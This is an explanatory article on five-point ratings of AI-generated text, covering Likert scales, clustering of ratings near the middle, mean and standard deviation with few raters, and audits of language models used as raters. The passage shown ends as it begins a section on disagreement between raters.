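# Five-point ratings of AI-generated text: clustering near the middle, disagreement, and mean ± standard deviation with few raters

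## What a five-point rating of generated text records

A five-point rating is a person's choice from five ordered answers, usually numbered 1 to 5. Researchers in natural language generation, the study of computer-written text, have long used these ratings to judge the quality of a system's text, and now use them for the answers, summaries and reports that large language models write. In a typical study, a handful of people read some of the text and rate how far they agree with a statement such as "This answer is accurate". The researchers then report the average rating with a measure of spread, for example 3.7 ± 1.1.

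A reader has to infer from that figure what the raters thought. It combines several people's judgements, often of several texts, and those people may have understood the statement differently.

### A rating task and its parts

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether two chatbots answer patients' questions correctly. Its staff ask both chatbots the same ten questions and give the twenty answers to five physicians. For each answer, every physician rates the statement "This answer is accurate" as 1 (strongly disagree), 2 (disagree), 3 (neither agree nor disagree), 4 (agree) or 5 (strongly agree).

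The statement together with its five choices is a rating item. Each physician is a rater, and each of the twenty answers is an output. A condition is one cell of the study's design. This study has two conditions, one for each chatbot, with ten outputs in each. It would have four if half of the questions were about medicines and half about diet, and the staff wanted to compare the topics. The physicians produce 100 ratings, five for each output.

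In *Empowering Informal Caregivers of Persons With Early-Stage Dementia by Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put 32 questions that people caring for a relative with dementia commonly ask to two versions of ChatGPT-4o, the public one and one they had enhanced with specially written prompts. Twelve raters, most of them nurses, physicians and social workers, judged the 64 answers on nine items, the first of which was "The response is accurate." The items had seven points rather than five, but the rating task has the same parts. The questions covered four topics, which with two versions of the model made eight conditions. Six raters judged the answers on three of the topics, and the other six judged the answers on the fourth. A difference in ratings between the fourth topic and the rest could therefore come from the answers or from the raters.

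A five-point rating records only which category the rater chose. A physician who chooses 4 for "This answer is accurate" may mean that most of the answer is right, or that she is fairly sure all of it is right.

The wording of the item matters just as much, because a paper's name for a quality is a poor guide to what the raters judged. *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) compares three papers that report ratings of "Fluency". In the first, raters judged whether a question was fluent. The second defined fluency as good grammatical and syntactic form, and the third required both correct grammar and correct logic. A text can be grammatical without being fluent or logical, so the three papers measured different things. When the name, definition and instructions conflict, Belz and colleagues go by the question and instructions that the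 raters saw.

### A single item and a summed scale

Many studies call any five-point item a Likert scale, after the American psychologist Rensis Likert, but his own method added up a person's scores on a list of statements. *A Simple and Reliable Method of Scoring the Thurstone Attitude Scales*, by Likert, Roslow and Murphy, described the method in the early 1930s. People read statements on one subject, such as war or birth control, and answered each with one of five choices, from strongly agree to strongly disagree, with a question mark in the middle. The researchers had decided beforehand which end of the attitude would count as high. They scored strong agreement as 5 and strong disagreement as 1 when a statement favoured that end, and reversed the values when it opposed it.

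They also made sure that the statements belonged together. They threw out any statement that people of opposite views might answer alike, such as "Compulsory military training in all countries should be reduced but not eliminated". Someone who wants no training at all could disagree with it, and so could someone who wants more. A fluency item that covers both grammar and logic has much the same defect. Then, for each statement, they compared the quarter of people with the highest totals to the quarter with the lowest. If both groups scored about the same, the statement did not distinguish people as the others did, and they counted it as worthless for that list.

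Likert and colleagues compared their sums with scores from an older procedure by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which a group of judges gave each statement its value. On all ten lists they tried, the sums agreed better between two versions of the same list than Thurstone's scores did, after they adjusted for the number of statements.

Strictly speaking, a Likert scale is a set of rating items whose values are added into one score. The physicians' single statement about accuracy is only one item. To make a scale, the hospital would need several statements about accuracy ("The answer contains no false statement", "A specialist would find nothing to correct") and would add up each physician's replies. If a physician read one statement oddly, it would then have little effect on the score. With a single item, there are no replies to other items for comparison, so an ambiguous statement can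 go unnoticed.

Using several items does not by itself produce a scale. Zhou and colleagues used nine, but these covered different qualities, from clarity to possible harm, and the team analysed each one separately. *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026) is closer in approach to the older work. Its participants rated each translation or summary on several seven-point items, each running between two opposite adjectives, so that the researchers could identify the dimensions of quality behind the adjectives. The study needed 350 participants for the translations and 425 for the summaries, which may partly explain why most studies of generated text use single items.

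### Order and distance

Statisticians call data ordinal when the categories have an order but the distances between them are unknown. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because the winner may have come in a second or a minute ahead of the runner-up. Interval data have equal distances between neighboring values, as in degrees Celsius, where the step from 10 to 11 is as large as the step from 30 to 31.

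A five-point rating puts answers in order, but the points may not be equally far apart, and sometimes the labels alone show that they aren't. *Benchmark evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, a test of language models on headache cases, used what it called a five-point Likert scale, although its raters graded the answers rather than their agreement with a statement. For diagnostic accuracy, 5 meant completely accurate, 4 meant more than 75% accurate, and 3 meant about as accurate as inaccurate. An answer that is 80% accurate and an answer with one small error both get a 4, but correcting the small error raises the rating to 5. No label fits an answer that is two-thirds accurate.

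Agreement items have no percentages to show how far apart the labels are, so researchers have to assume something about the distances. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation*, explain why the assumption is easier to defend for a summed scale than for a single item. In a summed scale, one person answers many items with the same labels and presumably reads "agree" and "strongly agree" the same way each time. Averaging a single item over raters combines labels from different people, and a small step for one rater may be a large step for another. Statisticians still disagree about how much harm such averaging does.

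### Five ratings and their summaries

If the five physicians rated one of the hospital's twenty answers 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5, the usual summaries would be as follows.

| Summary | How to find it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the ratings and divide by how many there are: 18 ÷ 5 | 3.6 |
| Median | Put the ratings in order and take the middle one | 4 |
| Mode | Take the most frequent rating | 4 |
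| Standard deviation (SD) | Find the typical distance of the ratings from their mean, in the steps below | 1.14 |
| Interquartile range | Take the distance between the rating a quarter of the way up the ordered list and the rating three quarters of the way up | 1 (from 3 to 4) |

The ratings differ from their mean by −1.6, −0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.4. The squares of these differences add up to 5.2. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of ratings, gives 1.3, and the square root of 1.3 gives an SD of 1.14. Some software divides by 5 instead, which gives 1.02. The difference would be negligible with hundreds of ratings, but with five it changes "± 1.1" to "± 1.0". The interquartile range also depends on the method used. One method leaves out the median and takes the midpoints of the two remaining pairs, 2.5 and 4.5, which doubles the range to 2.

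The mean and the SD both treat the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. The median depends only on the order of the ratings, and the mode does not depend even on that. The quartiles (here 3 and 4) can be found from the order alone, but subtracting one from the other to get the interquartile range assumes that the distances between ratings are meaningful.

Textbooks call the mean, median and mode "measures of central tendency" because each gives a single value for the middle or bulk of the data. Psychologists use a similar term, "central tendency bias", for a rater's habit of avoiding the ends of the scale, such as choosing 2 when 1 would be honest or 4 when 5 would be. A mean in the middle is not evidence of this bias. If five physicians choose 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, their mean is 3, even though four of them chose an end of the scale.

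### How researchers have used these ratings

Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, a short history of the field, writes that by 2010 researchers who asked people to judge generated text mostly used Likert scales or had people rank several texts. Amidei and colleagues reviewed 135 papers from specialist conferences over the decade that ended in 2019. Of these, 37 used Likert scales and 48 used other rating scales, and both kinds most often had five points. Among the 37, 31 treated the numbers as interval data, and only one used the scale as a summed scale. The reviewers inferred how each paper treated its data from the statistics it reported. Their split between Likert and other scales also needs some caution, because 64 papers either did not say which they had used or named it imprecisely. Regardless of how the scales are classified, 68 papers treated their ratings as interval data, and three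 of them gave a reason.

Those figures predate the dominance of large language models in the field. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) covers more recent practice. It reviews 284 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025, all of which used people to evaluate longer generated texts. Likert scales appeared in 22% of the papers, numeric scales in 21%, yes-or-no judgements in 26% and comparisons between two texts in 22%. Only 9% of the papers reported an SD, a standard error or a confidence interval for the human judgements.

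Mei and colleagues did not record whether papers treated their ratings as ordinal or interval, so their survey cannot show whether the habits of the 2010s have changed. Those habits seem to persist, even among specialists in evaluation. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to sort the quality criteria in thousands of papers. They had two people check 155 of the results on a single item, scored from 1 (wrong) to 5 (perfect), and called this a Likert scale. They report the two people's averages, 4.45 and 4.81, as a sign that the sorting was acceptable. The study's main finding is that human evaluation is becoming less common. The share of text-generation papers with any human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025, while the share that used a language model as the judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46%.

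Five-point scales remain a standard tool in medicine. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reviewed 71 health-care studies published up to July 2025 and found five-point Likert scales in at least 24 of them, usually with five or fewer raters. The names of criteria were inconsistent here too, with "usefulness" meaning relevance, completeness or clarity depending on the study.

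Reiter doubts that rating scales suit the newest systems. Language models nearly always write fluently, so the remaining problems are wrong facts, omissions and advice that does not fit the situation. Ratings seem to him to work less well for these problems, and more researchers now ask knowledgeable people to mark the specific problems in a text.

### Reading a reported "3.7 ± 1.1"

Papers often leave unclear who did the rating. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 tasks in which people had labelled or judged text. Most papers gave some account of how they recruited people and what expertise those people had, but they often left out whether the raters were trained for the task and how far they agreed. These omissions were worst where the task was to evaluate a model. Nearly a quarter of the papers that Mei and colleagues read did not give the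 number of raters.

The 3.7 may be the mean of several people's ratings of one answer, one person's ratings of many answers, or a mixture. Arithmetic sometimes narrows the possibilities. The mean of five whole-number ratings can be 3.6 or 3.8 but not 3.7, so this one cannot come from five physicians who each rated the same answer once. The "± 1.1" reflects how much people differ if several of them rated one answer, or how much the answers differ in one person's judgment if that person rated many. Some papers instead put a standard error after the sign, which measures the uncertainty of the mean rather than the spread of the ratings.

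*SurveyWeave* (2026) tests a system that writes surveys of research literature. Each of 25 surveys received one rating for usefulness, and the mean was 4.28. Raters scored 88% of the surveys "good" or "excellent" and none below 3. If those two labels stand for 4 and 5, there were ten fives, twelve fours and three threes. The raters had been assigned 45 surveys but finished 25, and no survey had a second rater, so the mean doesn't measure agreement between raters.

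The meaning of an average rating depends on which conditions it covers. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* put 50 questions about oral cancer to six models, three times each, and three reviewers rated all 900 answers. A single mean over the 2,700 ratings would combine six models, and easy questions with hard ones. The dementia study shows how confusing such pooling can be. Over all four topics, Zhou and colleagues give a mean satisfaction of 5.44 for the public version of ChatGPT-4o and 4.58 for the enhanced one, yet they conclude from a test on the same ratings that the enhanced version satisfied the raters more. The enhanced version was ahead by 0.53 on the questions about cultural values and also scored higher on dementia literacy. Either satisfaction with it was much lower on the other two topics or one of the published figures is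 wrong, and the pooled means are not enough to tell which.

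## Why ratings gather near the middle of the scale

Suppose that 45 of the hospital's 100 ratings are 3s. The chatbots' answers may be mediocre, or the physicians may dislike choosing 1 or 5. The physicians may also have been unsure and made a cautious guess, or used "neither agree nor disagree" to mean that they did not know. If the hospital looks only at each answer's average, a 3 may also come from physicians who chose 2 and 4. Each explanation calls for a different response, but the hospital cannot tell from the 3s alone which one is right.

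### A habit of avoiding the ends

Central tendency bias usually means a habit of avoiding the ends of a scale when answering. *Zero party data between hype and hope*, a paper about information that customers volunteer to companies, describes people who tick "agree" rather than "strongly agree" because they prefer to be somewhere in the middle. It quotes the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who called this bias "one of the most obstinate" in his field. The habit turns 1s into 2s and 5s into 4s, so it doesn't necessarily add any 3s.

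Some raters favor the exact midpoint, a separate habit that *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles* calls midpoint response style. Its opposite is extreme response style, a tendency to choose 1 and 5. Both show up across largely unrelated items. If one physician on a panel of five gives nearly every answer a 3 for accuracy, tone and length, the 3s probably reflect the physician more than the answers, and that physician supplies a fifth of the panel's ratings.

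Some groups of raters do not avoid the ends of the scale. In *Perceiving material qualities from moving contours*, participants watched animations of materials and rated how dense, flexible or wobbly each one looked, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers were worried about central tendency bias, so they drew a histogram of all the ratings before analysing them. The ratings clustered at 0 and 1, which rules out a general reluctance to use the ends, although the pooled histogram could still hide one or two reluctant people.

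### A best guess under uncertainty

Psychologists observed that judgments shift toward the middle of a range in perception experiments long before they became concerned about the effect in questionnaires. The American psychologist Harry Hollingworth described it in a 1910 article, which he reprinted in *Experimental Studies in Judgment*. He showed students at Barnard College a grey cardboard square for five seconds, had them wait another five, and then asked them to find the square of the same size among thirty on the wall. In one experiment, ten students worked through several series of five sizes each. For each new series, Hollingworth dropped the smallest square and added a larger one, so a given square began as the largest of its series and ended as the smallest. On average, the students judged a square 7 cm wide to be about 0.2 cm too small when it was the largest in its series and about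 0.3 cm too large when it was the smallest.

Hollingworth concluded that people adapt to the middle of a series, come to expect it, and shift their other judgements towards it. In his earlier study of arm movements, people made hardly any such error when they judged a movement outside a series. The pull in his experiments was therefore towards the middle of the things people had judged, not the middle of the answer scale. These two middles can differ when people rate generated text. A physician who has just read fifteen good answers may expect a 4 and so rate a poor sixteenth answer too high.

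Later researchers explained the same pull with Bayesian statistics, which combines what a person expected with what she now observes and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. Suppose a physician expects an answer to deserve a rating of *m*, and her reading of it suggests *x*. Her best estimate is then

*m* + *b*(*x* − *m*), where *b* = *V*q ÷ (*V*q + *V*e).

Here *V*q is the variance in quality among the answers and *V*e is the variance of her reading errors. If she reads accurately, *V*e is small and *b* is close to 1, so she relies mostly on what she has read. If the two variances are equal, *b* is 0.5, and she gives a 4 to an answer that seems like a 5 when she expected a 3.

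The Bayesian explanation predicts that the pull towards the centre should grow as people become less sure. In *Confidence and central tendency in perceptual judgment*, Xiang, Graeber and colleagues (2021) found that less confident people made judgements that were closer to the centre and varied more. The same happened when the researchers made the stimuli harder to perceive, which is better evidence than the correlation alone. They add that other explanations could also fit their results.

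People may believe that extreme values are less likely than others even after being told that all values are equally likely. In *Central tendency bias in belief elicitation*, participants bid in an auction against a machine that picked its bids at random from a fixed range. They knew that every bid in the range was equally likely, and the researchers rewarded them for reporting their beliefs about the machine's bid accurately. Most still reported that values near the ends of the range were less likely than values further inside it. The result held in seven versions of the experiment, and the researchers concluded that the reports reflected what people actually believed. If so, telling raters to use the whole scale would do little to change the ratings of those who sincerely think that extremes are rare.

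In *A Bayesian perspective on Likert scales and central tendency* (2018), the philosopher Igor Douven proposed that a rater has a spread of beliefs about the right answer and has to reduce it to one number. He reported two studies in support. *Pitch accent speakers exhibit speech-to-song transformation accompanied by reduced musicality ratings*, a study of how people hear repeated speech as song, uses his argument to interpret its own ratings. On this view, a rating at either end of the scale requires strong evidence, and an ambiguous stimulus or a lack of confidence weakens the evidence. A rating nearer the middle is then a reasonable report of moderate evidence rather than a sign of indecision.

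Suppose one of the physicians thinks an answer is probably excellent but has some doubts, and assigns the following probabilities to the rating it deserves.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

She thinks 5 is the most likely rating, but the average of the five ratings, weighted by the probability she gives each, is 3.95. She should choose 5 for the best chance of being exactly right, or 4 to avoid being far wrong. She is willing to use 5, but because the scale stops there, any doubt about it can only lower her average. A colleague with no idea which rating is right would give each a probability of 0.2, and his average would be exactly 3.

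The ends of a scale can cause some of the clustering near the middle without any reasoning by the rater. Mullally (1967), in *The Effects of Exposure Time on the Error of Central Tendency*, considered several interpretations of the shift toward the middle in her experiment and attributed the largest part of it to how she had constructed the stimulus and response scales. Careless mistakes have a similar effect on a five-point scale. They can only lower the rating of an answer that deserves a 5 or raise the rating of one that deserves a 1, so the average ratings of the best and worst answers move toward the middle even if the mistakes are random.

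### "Don't know", split panels and middling answers

The meaning of a 3 depends partly on its label. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) gives the example of the item "I like robots", with "I do not know" as the middle answer. If answers cluster there, people are probably uncertain whether they like robots. If the middle answer were "neither agree nor disagree", the same cluster could come from people who are sure they are indifferent to robots.

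The hospital's form has the second wording, but some physicians may use it as if it had the first. A cardiologist may be unable to tell whether an answer about a skin disease is accurate. The form gives her no way to say so, and 3 is the least committal choice. The *Zero party data* paper warns that when a question has no "don't know" option, people without an opinion have to pick an answer that may not reflect any attitude they hold.

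On a five-point item, someone who is sure that the truth lies in the middle and someone who does not know would both choose 3. Asking people to mark a range on a scale instead of a point can separate the two. *The Interval Consensus Model* reports a study that used this method for phrases that express probability. For "fifty-fifty chance", the model's estimate of the group's consensus was a very narrow range centred on 50%. Someone with no idea what a phrase meant would presumably mark a wide range with the same centre.

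An average of 3 can come from a 2 and a 4, without any rater choosing 3. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) points out that on a four-point scale the same pair averages to the label "agree", although one of the two judges disagreed. Some answers do deserve a 3. If a chatbot explains a disease correctly but gets half of the treatment wrong, a physician who neither agrees nor disagrees that the answer is accurate has used the scale properly, and pushing her away from the midpoint would make her rating worse.

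### Telling the causes apart

To help distinguish the likely causes of middle ratings, the hospital could mix in a few answers whose quality it already knows. For example, it could add two that one specialist wrote and another checked, and two with an error that any physician should recognise. It could also ask for a confidence rating with each judgement and provide a "cannot judge" box.

| Cause of the middling scores | What the hospital would see |
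|---|---|
| Avoidance of the ends | The same physicians give 2s and 4s even to the planted answers, and say they are confident |
| A best guess under uncertainty | The planted answers get 1s and 5s; 3s go with low confidence and become rarer when physicians have more time or better information |
| Midpoint used for "don't know" | Many 3s move to the "cannot judge" box |
| Averages of opposed ratings | Few individual ratings are 3s |
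| Middling answers | Physicians are confident of their 3s, agree on them, and can name what is right and wrong in the answer |

More than one row can apply to the same panel, or even to the same physician. Four planted answers rated by five people give only 20 ratings, which is too few for precise estimates but enough to notice if nobody ever chooses a 5. Without the planted answers, the hospital could not tell whether the physicians were avoiding the top rating or had seen no excellent answers.

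### What the pull costs a comparison

A simple formula shows what happens to a study when its raters lean towards the middle. Let *q* be the rating that an output deserves, on a continuous scale from 1 to 5. The rating it receives is

rating = 3 + *b*(*q* − 3) + noise,

where the noise averages zero and has an SD of σ. If *b* is 1, there is no pull. If *b* is 0, every output gets a 3 apart from the noise. For values in between, two outputs that deserve *q*₁ and *q*₂ receive ratings that differ by only *b*(*q*₁ − *q*₂) on average, while σ stays the same.

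If the first chatbot's answers deserve 4.5, the second's deserve 3.5, and *b* is 0.5, the expected means are 3.75 and 3.25, so the expected difference is half the real one. With σ = 1 and five independent ratings for each chatbot, the standard error of the difference between the means is √(1/5 + 1/5), or 0.63. The difference would be 1.6 standard errors without the pull, but is 0.8 with it. To get back to 1.6, the hospital would need 20 ratings for each chatbot instead of five. In general, the number of ratings needed increases by a factor of 1/*b*², so even a mild pull with *b* = 0.8 requires about 56% more ratings.

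Rescaling the results afterwards does not help. If the hospital somehow knew that *b* was 0.5, it could double every rating's distance from 3 and recover the one-point difference, but this would also double the noise.

Rounding ratings to whole numbers loses more information. With *b* = 0.5 and no noise, every output that deserves a rating between 2 and 4, which is half of the scale, is rounded to 3. A perfect output gets a 4 and a terrible one gets a 2, so no output gets a 1 or a 5.

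The formula assumes that noise arises when a rater picks a category, for instance because she wavers between 3 and 4 or clicks the wrong button. But some noise comes from how she reads the text, and the pull toward the middle shrinks that noise along with the real differences. The pull therefore harms comparisons between chatbots less than the formula implies. It also lowers the ratings' SD, which a reader could easily mistake for agreement among the physicians.

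If raters lean towards some typical score *m* instead of the midpoint, *m* replaces 3 in the formula. Differences between outputs still shrink by *b*, but the scores gather around *m*.

### An audit of AI raters

Researchers increasingly use language models as raters, so it matters whether the models also favour the middle of the scale. The clearest test so far comes from medicine and uses the Clock Drawing Test, whose scale has fixed definitions and for which there were already human scores to compare the models with. A patient draws a clock face showing ten past eleven, and raters score the drawing from 0 (unrecognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Low scores can be a sign of cognitive impairment.

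In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and other models score 597 drawings from a large American study of older people. They chose 100 drawings for each human score except 0, for which only 97 were available. Because the six human scores were about equally common, any clustering of the models' scores near the middle could not be due to an excess of middling drawings. The instructions described all six levels, including both ends.

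GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, and a vision model that the researchers had trained on human-scored clocks did so on 91%. But GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that humans scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that humans scored 5. Agreement within one point doesn't count these as errors, so a rater who made both mistakes every time and got everything else right would score 100%.

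When the correct score is at the end of a scale, any wrong score must be closer to the middle, so a rater who makes mistakes will inevitably make some in that direction. The trained model's error rate is a rough baseline for these mistakes. It scored too close to the middle on about 26% of the drawings, compared with 34% for GPT-5. The difference of about 8 percentage points is a fairer measure of GPT-5's tendency towards the middle than either percentage. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet showed the same pattern more strongly than GPT-5, and GPT-5 showed it again on a separate set of drawings from Thailand.

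Zhang and colleagues then tried two changes to the instructions. They first included 30 scored drawings as examples for GPT-5, five for each level, in case it had never learned what a 0 or a 5 looked like. In a separate test, they removed the medical wording, in case the model gave cautious responses to anything that resembled a diagnosis.

| Instructions to GPT-5 | Within one point | 0s scored correctly | 5s scored correctly |
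|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the six levels | 92% | 35% | 22% |
| Descriptions and 30 scored examples | 94% | 41% | 52% |
| Descriptions without medical wording | 87% | 37% | 5% |

The examples helped a lot with the best drawings and only a little with the worst. The plain wording made things worse, which counts against the idea of medical caution.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the pull toward the middle is a scoring tendency and not a failure of perception, since GPT-5 could give a 5 and did so for 26 drawings that deserved a 4. Those 5s allow another reading, because GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26% of the 4s and only 22% of the actual 5s, so its top score barely distinguished between them. A rater who only avoided high scores would still give more 5s to the better drawings. GPT-5 may instead have lacked information about where the human scorers drew the line between the two levels, which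 fits the improvement with examples. The pattern at the bottom of the scale looks more like avoidance of the extreme score. GPT-5 gave a 0 to 34 drawings that deserved it and to only two that deserved a 1, so its 0s were usually correct, but it gave too few of them.

The harm depends on how someone uses the scores. The audit treats a score of 3 or lower as a sign of impairment, so a shift from 0 to 1 or from 5 to 4 does not change the result. Such a shift would still matter to a doctor tracking a patient's decline over several years, or to a researcher averaging the scores.

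Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn to avoid extremes from training on human preferences, but they did not test this. The models they audited have newer successors, which may behave differently at the ends of the scale.

### Raters who settle on another score

In other studies, the most common score is not in the middle of the scale. British universities rate research on a four-level scale from 1 to 4, with a midpoint of 2.5. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, had language models score 58 articles from one university department on this scale, 30 times each. When Gemini 2.0 Flash read the articles as PDF files, it gave a 3 in 1,657 of 1,740 attempts, or 95%. The department's reviewers had used all four levels.

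Gemini's scores fit a pull towards a typical score better than a pull towards the middle of the scale, although the researchers describe them as compressed around the midpoint. A rater drawn to the middle of this scale should hesitate between 2 and 3. Published articles are usually neither worthless nor "world-leading" (the definition of a 4), and staff had submitted these articles as their best work, so a 3 was a reasonable expectation before Gemini read them. The clustering also depends partly on the model, since two versions of ChatGPT that scored the same articles varied more, with averages from just under 3 to nearly 4 when they saw the full text.

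Such scores still contain a little information. Langfeldt and colleagues averaged the 30 scores for each article and compared the resulting ranking with the department's judgements. The correlations were positive for every model and every form of the text. If a model gives an article a 3 almost every time, the occasional 2 or 4 separates it from the others, and collecting enough of these scores takes many repetitions.

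People also cluster their ratings. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) describes a 1968 American study in which intelligence officers graded reports on two six-step scales, rating source reliability from A to F and the credibility of the information from 1 to 6. Of the 36 possible combinations, the officers chose B2, one step below the top on both scales, in 518 of 695 cases. They chose matching steps, such as C3 or D4, 87% of the time, which suggests that they often made one overall judgement and recorded it twice. It may also be that most of the reports were good but not perfect.

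A model's score may leave out some of the information the model has about a text's quality. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had the open models Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 rate 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They recorded the activity inside each network just before it gave a score, then trained simple statistical models, called probes, to predict human experts' judgments of the same summaries from these recordings.

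The probes agreed with the experts better than the models' own scores did in seven of eight cases. For coherence, Gemma's agreement rose from 0.50 to 0.68 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The exception was Gemma on consistency, and the gains for relevance were small enough to be due to chance. The probes also had the advantage of training on 1,280 summaries with expert ratings, while the models had seen none. Haldar and colleagues checked for this by training a probe on the models' scores alone, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

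The largest improvement was for fluency, where both models' scores had agreed with the experts' less than would be expected by chance. The instructions may partly explain the low agreement, because they told the models to look for formatting problems in summaries that were all in lower case.

Haldar and colleagues measured agreement, not the spread of the scores, so their results show that a score can lose information but not that it does so by drifting towards the middle. However, their scoring method could cause some drift. They averaged the numbers from 1 to 5, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it, and rounded the result. The same calculation gave the doubtful physician a 4, although the physician's most likely rating was 5. To find out whether an AI judge avoids the ends of the scale, researchers should look at its probabilities before averaging them.

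### Whether a different format helps

Many researchers label only the ends of a five-point scale, so raters have to decide for themselves what a 2, 3 or 4 means. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021) surveyed 45 papers that had hired online workers to judge generated text. Of the 24 that used a five-point scale, 19 had labelled only its two ends, with words such as "lowest" and "highest". Describing each point should reduce the guesswork and the uncertainty that leads to cautious ratings.

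Descriptions are not enough for AI raters, as the clock drawings showed, and the way they are presented can also change the scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave models a description of each score from 1 to 5 and then changed details that should not matter. When they listed the descriptions from 5 down to 1, GPT-4o changed its score for 24% of the answers in one test set. Replacing the numbers with letter grades changed 18% of the scores, and adding a reference answer labelled as a 5 changed 46%. Some of those last changes may have been improvements, since earlier studies had found that reference answers make AI judges more accurate. Even so, scores from two studies are hard to compare unless the instructions were identical.

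A scale with an even number of points has no midpoint. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) uses four points for a question about confidence, from "uncertain" to "certain", partly to reduce central tendency bias. Its annotators had agreed better with four points than with five, with an alpha of 0.69 against 0.58. This supports the claim that people found the shorter scale easier to use consistently, but it does not show that the bias fell, because a rater who used to choose the midpoint may now choose one of the two points beside it. On an even-numbered scale without a "cannot judge" option, the cardiologist would also have to agree or disagree with an answer she cannot assess, and the hospital would no longer see that she was unsure.

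A slider lets the rater choose any position on a line. In 2011, Belz and Kow pointed out that a rater whose opinion falls between two points of a numbered scale has to give an inaccurate answer, and that a slider avoids this problem. The gain seems to be small. In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked online workers how positive or negative 100 product reviews were, and collected ten judgements of each review on a seven-point scale, on a slider, and on a blank line that workers clicked. Real differences between the reviews accounted for 74% of the variation in single ratings with both the seven-point scale and the slider, and 64% with the blank line. Average ratings matched the reviewers' own star ratings almost equally well in all three formats. Workers were fastest with the slider, and with only one rating per review, the slider came closest to a ranking built from many comparisons.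 *Capturing Richer Information* (2020) also reports that continuous lines tend to produce much the same answers as Likert-type scales.

If uncertainty pulls ratings toward the middle, the pull should persist when raters use a slider. A physician whose beliefs about the right rating average 3.95 can set the slider at 3.95 instead of rounding to 4, but she will not move it to 5. The handle's starting position can also bias ratings.

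Comparisons have no midpoint or ends. If a physician says which of two answers is more accurate, it makes no difference whether she would have rated them 4 and 2 or 5 and 1. But twenty answers form 190 pairs, so five physicians would make 950 judgements to compare every pair, instead of 100 to rate each answer. In best-worst scaling, a rater sees several texts at once, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. Han and colleagues cite evidence that this method is more reliable than rating scales for judging sentiment, but takes about four and a half times as long as assigning categories. In their own study, they used an elaborate version of it as the standard for the other formats, and recommended the slider for large collections because it gave similar results for less work.

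Comparisons also don't show the hospital whether an answer is safe, because the better of two dangerous answers still ranks higher. RankME, which Novikova, Dušek and Rieser introduced in 2018, is one attempt to capture both how good each text is and how it compares with others. It combines a continuous scale with comparisons between texts.

Another way to do that is to have people rate each text on an ordinary scale with a reference text beside it. The best illustration is the experiment with online workers in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk*. It used 200 writing prompts, each with one story by a person and one by GPT-2. GPT-2 is an early language model, far weaker than today's, so its stories should have been easy to tell from those by people. Three workers rated each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. Some workers saw only one kind of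 story, and others saw both side by side. English teachers also rated the stories. The mean relevance ratings were as follows.

| Raters | Human stories | GPT-2 stories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who saw one kind of story (human stories rated on three different days) | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 | 0.02 to 0.27 |
| Workers who saw both side by side | 3.49 | 2.70 | 0.79 |
| English teachers | 3.82 | 2.54 | 1.28 |

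Workers who saw only GPT-2's stories rated them nearly as high as other workers rated the human-written ones. When workers saw both kinds together, the gap in ratings was nearly three times the largest earlier gap, while the SD of the ratings stayed at about 1.3. In the formula, this corresponds to a larger *b* with no increase in noise.

The side-by-side layout brought out a difference in the workers' ratings only where the teachers also saw one. For grammar, the workers who saw both kinds of story gave them 3.83 and 3.82, and the teachers also found GPT-2's grammar as good as the human writers'. This suggests that the layout does not simply encourage people to invent differences.

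Inattention probably also kept the workers' ratings close together. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a task, which included reading a story of up to 150 words and rating it four times. If a share *c* of all ratings were random clicks, with an average of 3, the mean for a group of stories would be 3 + (1 − *c*)(*q* − 3), which is the compression formula with *b* = 1 − *c*. The researchers report means without the fast workers for only one day. Excluding those workers raised the mean coherence rating of the human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33 but hardly changed the ratings for relevance and likability. Inattentive raters can therefore pull a study's means towards the middle even if its careful raters don't favour the middle, and in that case finding more attentive raters is a higher priority than improving the scale.

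## What disagreement between raters means and how it is measured

Raters may disagree because some are inattentive, but careful raters may also disagree because some are stricter or have a different idea of a good answer. If one of the hospital's physicians rates an answer 4 and another rates it 2, any of these could be the reason. The hospital needs to know which, because asking more physicians will average out careless mistakes but will not settle what counts as a good answer.

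### Slips, severity and standards

A slip is a random error, such as misreading a dose. A physician who makes one might rate the same answer differently a week later. Raters' slips are independent of each other, so they tend to cancel out in an average.

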